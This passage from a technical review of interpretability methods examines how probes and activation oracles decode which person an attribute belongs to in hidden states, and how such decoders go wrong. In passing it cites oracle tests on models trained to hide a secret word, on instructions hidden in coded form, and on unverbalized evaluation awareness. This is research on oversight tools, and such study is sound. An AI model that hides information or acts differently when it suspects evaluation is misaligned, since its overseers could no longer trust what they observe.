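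Stereotypes made almost no difference in Dai and colleagues' test on the same kind of text. Their decoder needs only the attribute's state, but it returns the person's number rather than a name, so one still has to look up which name came first.

### What label matching leaves out

Propositional probes infer the relation from the type of value, so if a text says that Alice was born in France and lives in Thailand, the probes would report that she lives in both countries. The relation number in Dai and colleagues' grid might distinguish birthplace from residence, but combining the methods would require further tests.

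The algorithm also assigns every value to someone. If Alice only reads about France, and the country probe detects France, the algorithm will output that she lives there. This is a real risk because models also number items that the text doesn't link, as Dai, Heinzerling and Inui found. A test set should include texts that mention a country where none of the characters live.

With three people, the similarity measure no longer clearly separated the second from the third. The exchanges showed that the model distinguishes them, so the measure seems to be at fault. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt suggest that the 50 directions may include some unrelated to binding, or may miss part of it. They say the method may be too noisy for more than two entities. The accuracies in the table come from texts about two people and may not hold for longer lists.

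In ordinary text, a decoder might be able to start from a later mention of Alice instead of the first, because different expressions for the same person reportedly share a label. The shared label doesn't show that the later mention also holds her country.

### Decoders that answer in words

Propositional probes can report only values from a fixed list. Methods that describe hidden states in words don't have this limit, but they differ in how many positions they read. *Patchscopes* and SelfIE, both from 2024, use inspection prompts with a model without special training. LatentQA, from late 2024, trains the decoder with the LIT method to answer questions about hidden states. It reads every token of a chosen segment, such as the system prompt or the user's message.

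Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider range of tasks and gave them anything from one state to a long run of states. An *activation oracle* receives a prompt with the number of the layer, a placeholder for each state and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the method adds the state v to the decoder's own state h after the decoder's second layer:

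h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling makes v as long as h, so the decoder receives the direction of the original state but not its length.

In 600,000 of about a million training examples, the oracle must predict the tokens just before or after the states it receives. Half of these examples provide only one state. Given only the state at "France", for example, the oracle would have to produce "Alice lives in" to predict the three preceding tokens. Training therefore rewards the oracle for reading the owner's name from the attribute's state if the name is encoded there, and for making a plausible guess if it isn't.

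More recent work varies both the positions and the layers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives an oracle a single state, taken from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the model. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reads every layer, for up to 2,048 tokens of a transcript. Each state goes into the corresponding layer of the decoder. This gives the oracle far more information, but also lets it join "Alice" and "France" through its own attention.

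### One token, a pair or the whole text

Karvonen and colleagues compared reading one token with reading the full text on four tasks:

- finding a secret word that the model was trained to hint at
- recovering an instruction hidden in the prompt in coded form
- identifying the user's gender, which the model had learned in training
- naming the favourite food, sport and other attributes of invented people the model had learned about

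Reading the full text gave better results than reading a single token on every task except the secret word. On that task, an oracle trained only on questions about system prompts improved from 4.4% to 21.6% when it read only the token that opens the assistant's turn. On the gender task, reading the last ten tokens instead of the full text raised accuracy from 97.0% to 99.5%.

These results are weak guidance for facts stated in the context, because only the hidden instruction was in the prompt. More importantly, none of the tasks required the oracle to keep several people and their attributes apart. The full text may help with a single person because it contains more clues, but with Alice and Bob it also contains the other person's country.

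The beaker texts of Li and colleagues do involve several entities. Their main probe averaged the states of all eight tokens in a beaker's description and was about 75% accurate. Probes that read only the colour word reached 74% in one model and 68% in the other, so most of the information was available at that one token, although averaging helped somewhat. But these encoders read in both directions, so we can't tell from this result which tokens to read in a left-to-right model.

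A comparison for Alice and Bob would have to use tokens that don't give away the answer. If the researcher gives an oracle the states at "Alice" and "France" and asks where Alice lives, the oracle can output "France" because it is the only country in the input, even if the states contain no labels. Giving it the whole sentence about Alice creates the same problem.

A fairer test would also give the oracle the states at "Alice" and "Thailand" and ask whether the two belong together. An oracle that reads the labels should answer yes for "Alice" and "France" and no for "Alice" and "Thailand". To test a single token, the researcher could give the oracle only the state at "France" and ask whether the country belongs to Alice or Bob. If the texts assign the countries at random and vary the order of the sentences, guessing would be right 50% of the time in both tests. If the oracle succeeded with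 the pair but not the single token, that would mean it can match labels but can't read the owner's name from the attribute.

### A label without its text

An order label makes sense only in the text it came from. When Prakash and colleagues moved the final position's pre-retrieval state into an unrelated story, the model picked an option from the new story. An inspection prompt is also a new text, so if it includes a list of examples, "second" might lead the decoder to the second example. If it has no list, the decoder may make something up.

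It is hard to predict from patching how often this happens with trained oracles. Prakash and colleagues put each state back at the layer it came from, but Karvonen and colleagues insert it near the beginning of the decoder, so later layers process it again and may not use the label as a pointer.

To check for this error, one can insert the same state into two inspection prompts with different lists. Suppose the second country is Peru in one prompt and Italy in the other. If the decoder outputs Peru for the first prompt and Italy for the second, the state contains a label, and the decoder has filled in the country from its own prompt. If it outputs Thailand both times, the state probably contains the country itself.

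### The previous person's attribute

A decoder reading the state at the first "Bob" might answer "Where does this person live?" with "France", because that state may contain a copy of Alice's country and "this person" doesn't specify which person is meant.

The risk may be greater in conversations. When Bogdan and Lindsey had a user and an assistant take turns describing characters, traits from the user's descriptions could be decoded for somewhat longer than traits from the assistant's. So a decoder applied to the assistant's words might return an attribute of a character the user described.

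One can test whether the decoder is picking up the previous person's attribute by changing only Alice's country, say from France to Peru, and decoding the same token in Bob's sentence again. If the decoder's output for Bob is now Peru, it comes from Alice's country. Decoding at "Thailand" or the full stop after it is safer than decoding at "Bob", because the model has then processed Bob's own country. The error can still occur, because a copy of Alice's country can still be present at those later tokens.

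### Guesses and shortcuts

Karvonen and colleagues say that their oracles often guess wrong and are not trained to express uncertainty. An oracle that finds no country in a hidden state will therefore often name one anyway. The most direct check is to swap the countries in the source text and see whether they also swap in the description. But a decoder that always gives Alice the first country in the text would pass, so the check also has to change the order of the sentences.

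| Source text | Alice's country | Decoder that always says France | Decoder that always takes the first country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand. | France | France | France |
| Alice lives in Thailand. Bob lives in France. | Thailand | France | Thailand |
| Bob lives in Thailand. Alice lives in France. | France | France | Thailand |
| Bob lives in France. Alice lives in Thailand. | Thailand | France | France |

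Each shortcut gives the right answer for two of the four texts. A decoder's answers are evidence of binding only if they are right for all four texts, across many names and countries.

The order of the options in a question can also bias the decoder toward the one named last. To correct for this, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* asks whether the model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", asks again with the options reversed, and averages the difference between the two answers' scores over the two orderings.

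For Alice, this correction can be combined with the swap. Suppose the score of "France" minus the score of "Thailand" is the sum of three parts: x for what the hidden state shows about Alice, b for the order of the options, and c for a general preference for France. Swapping the countries in the source text changes the sign of x, and swapping the options changes the sign of b.

| | Question ends with "France" | Question ends with "Thailand" | Average |
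|---|---|---|---|
| Alice lives in France | x + b + c | x − b + c | x + c |
| Alice lives in Thailand | −x + b + c | −x − b + c | −x + c |

Half the difference between the two averages is x. With the invented values x = 1, b = 2 and c = 4, the four scores are 7, 3, 5 and 1. The decoder outputs France every time, but the hidden state still contains some information about where Alice lives. Real scores may not add up this neatly, but the example shows why a correct answer about the original text proves little and a wrong answer about the swapped text doesn't prove that the information is missing.

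A decoder might also name France only because the text mentioned it. Tang and colleagues controlled for this in their study of objects in boxes. In addition to probes for the contents of the box in question, they trained 100 probes to detect whether each object had appeared in the text. In one example, nine objects appear but only three are in the box. A decoder that lists all nine has only identified which objects the text mentions.

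### Layers that are too early or too late

Even at the right token, decoding from the wrong layer can give a wrong answer. Karvonen and colleagues got much worse results with states from the first tenth of a model than with states from the middle. They suggest that this is because early layers contain less of the relevant information and the oracles were not trained on states from those layers. On the secrets and gender tasks, states from three quarters of the way through the model also gave worse results than states from halfway.

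Their standard layer, halfway through the model, could be a poor choice for the final position. One of their models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, has 80 layers, so halfway is layer 40. In the closely related model that Prakash and colleagues studied, the final position still held an order label at layer 40, so an oracle would probably receive "second" but not "Thailand". At layer 60 it would probably receive the country, although that layer worked less well for finding secrets.

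A decoder that reads "France" at too early a layer might name the country correctly but guess the owner, because the link to Alice forms later. It is therefore best to read several layers and test the value and the owner separately at each.

With an oracle that reads every layer, like the one in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, a researcher doesn't have to make this choice. But a correct answer from the oracle doesn't show which token or layer the fact came from. To find out, the researcher could withhold the states at one position at a time and check when the answer becomes wrong. If two positions hold the same information, withholding only one may not change the answer, so the test should also withhold groups of positions.
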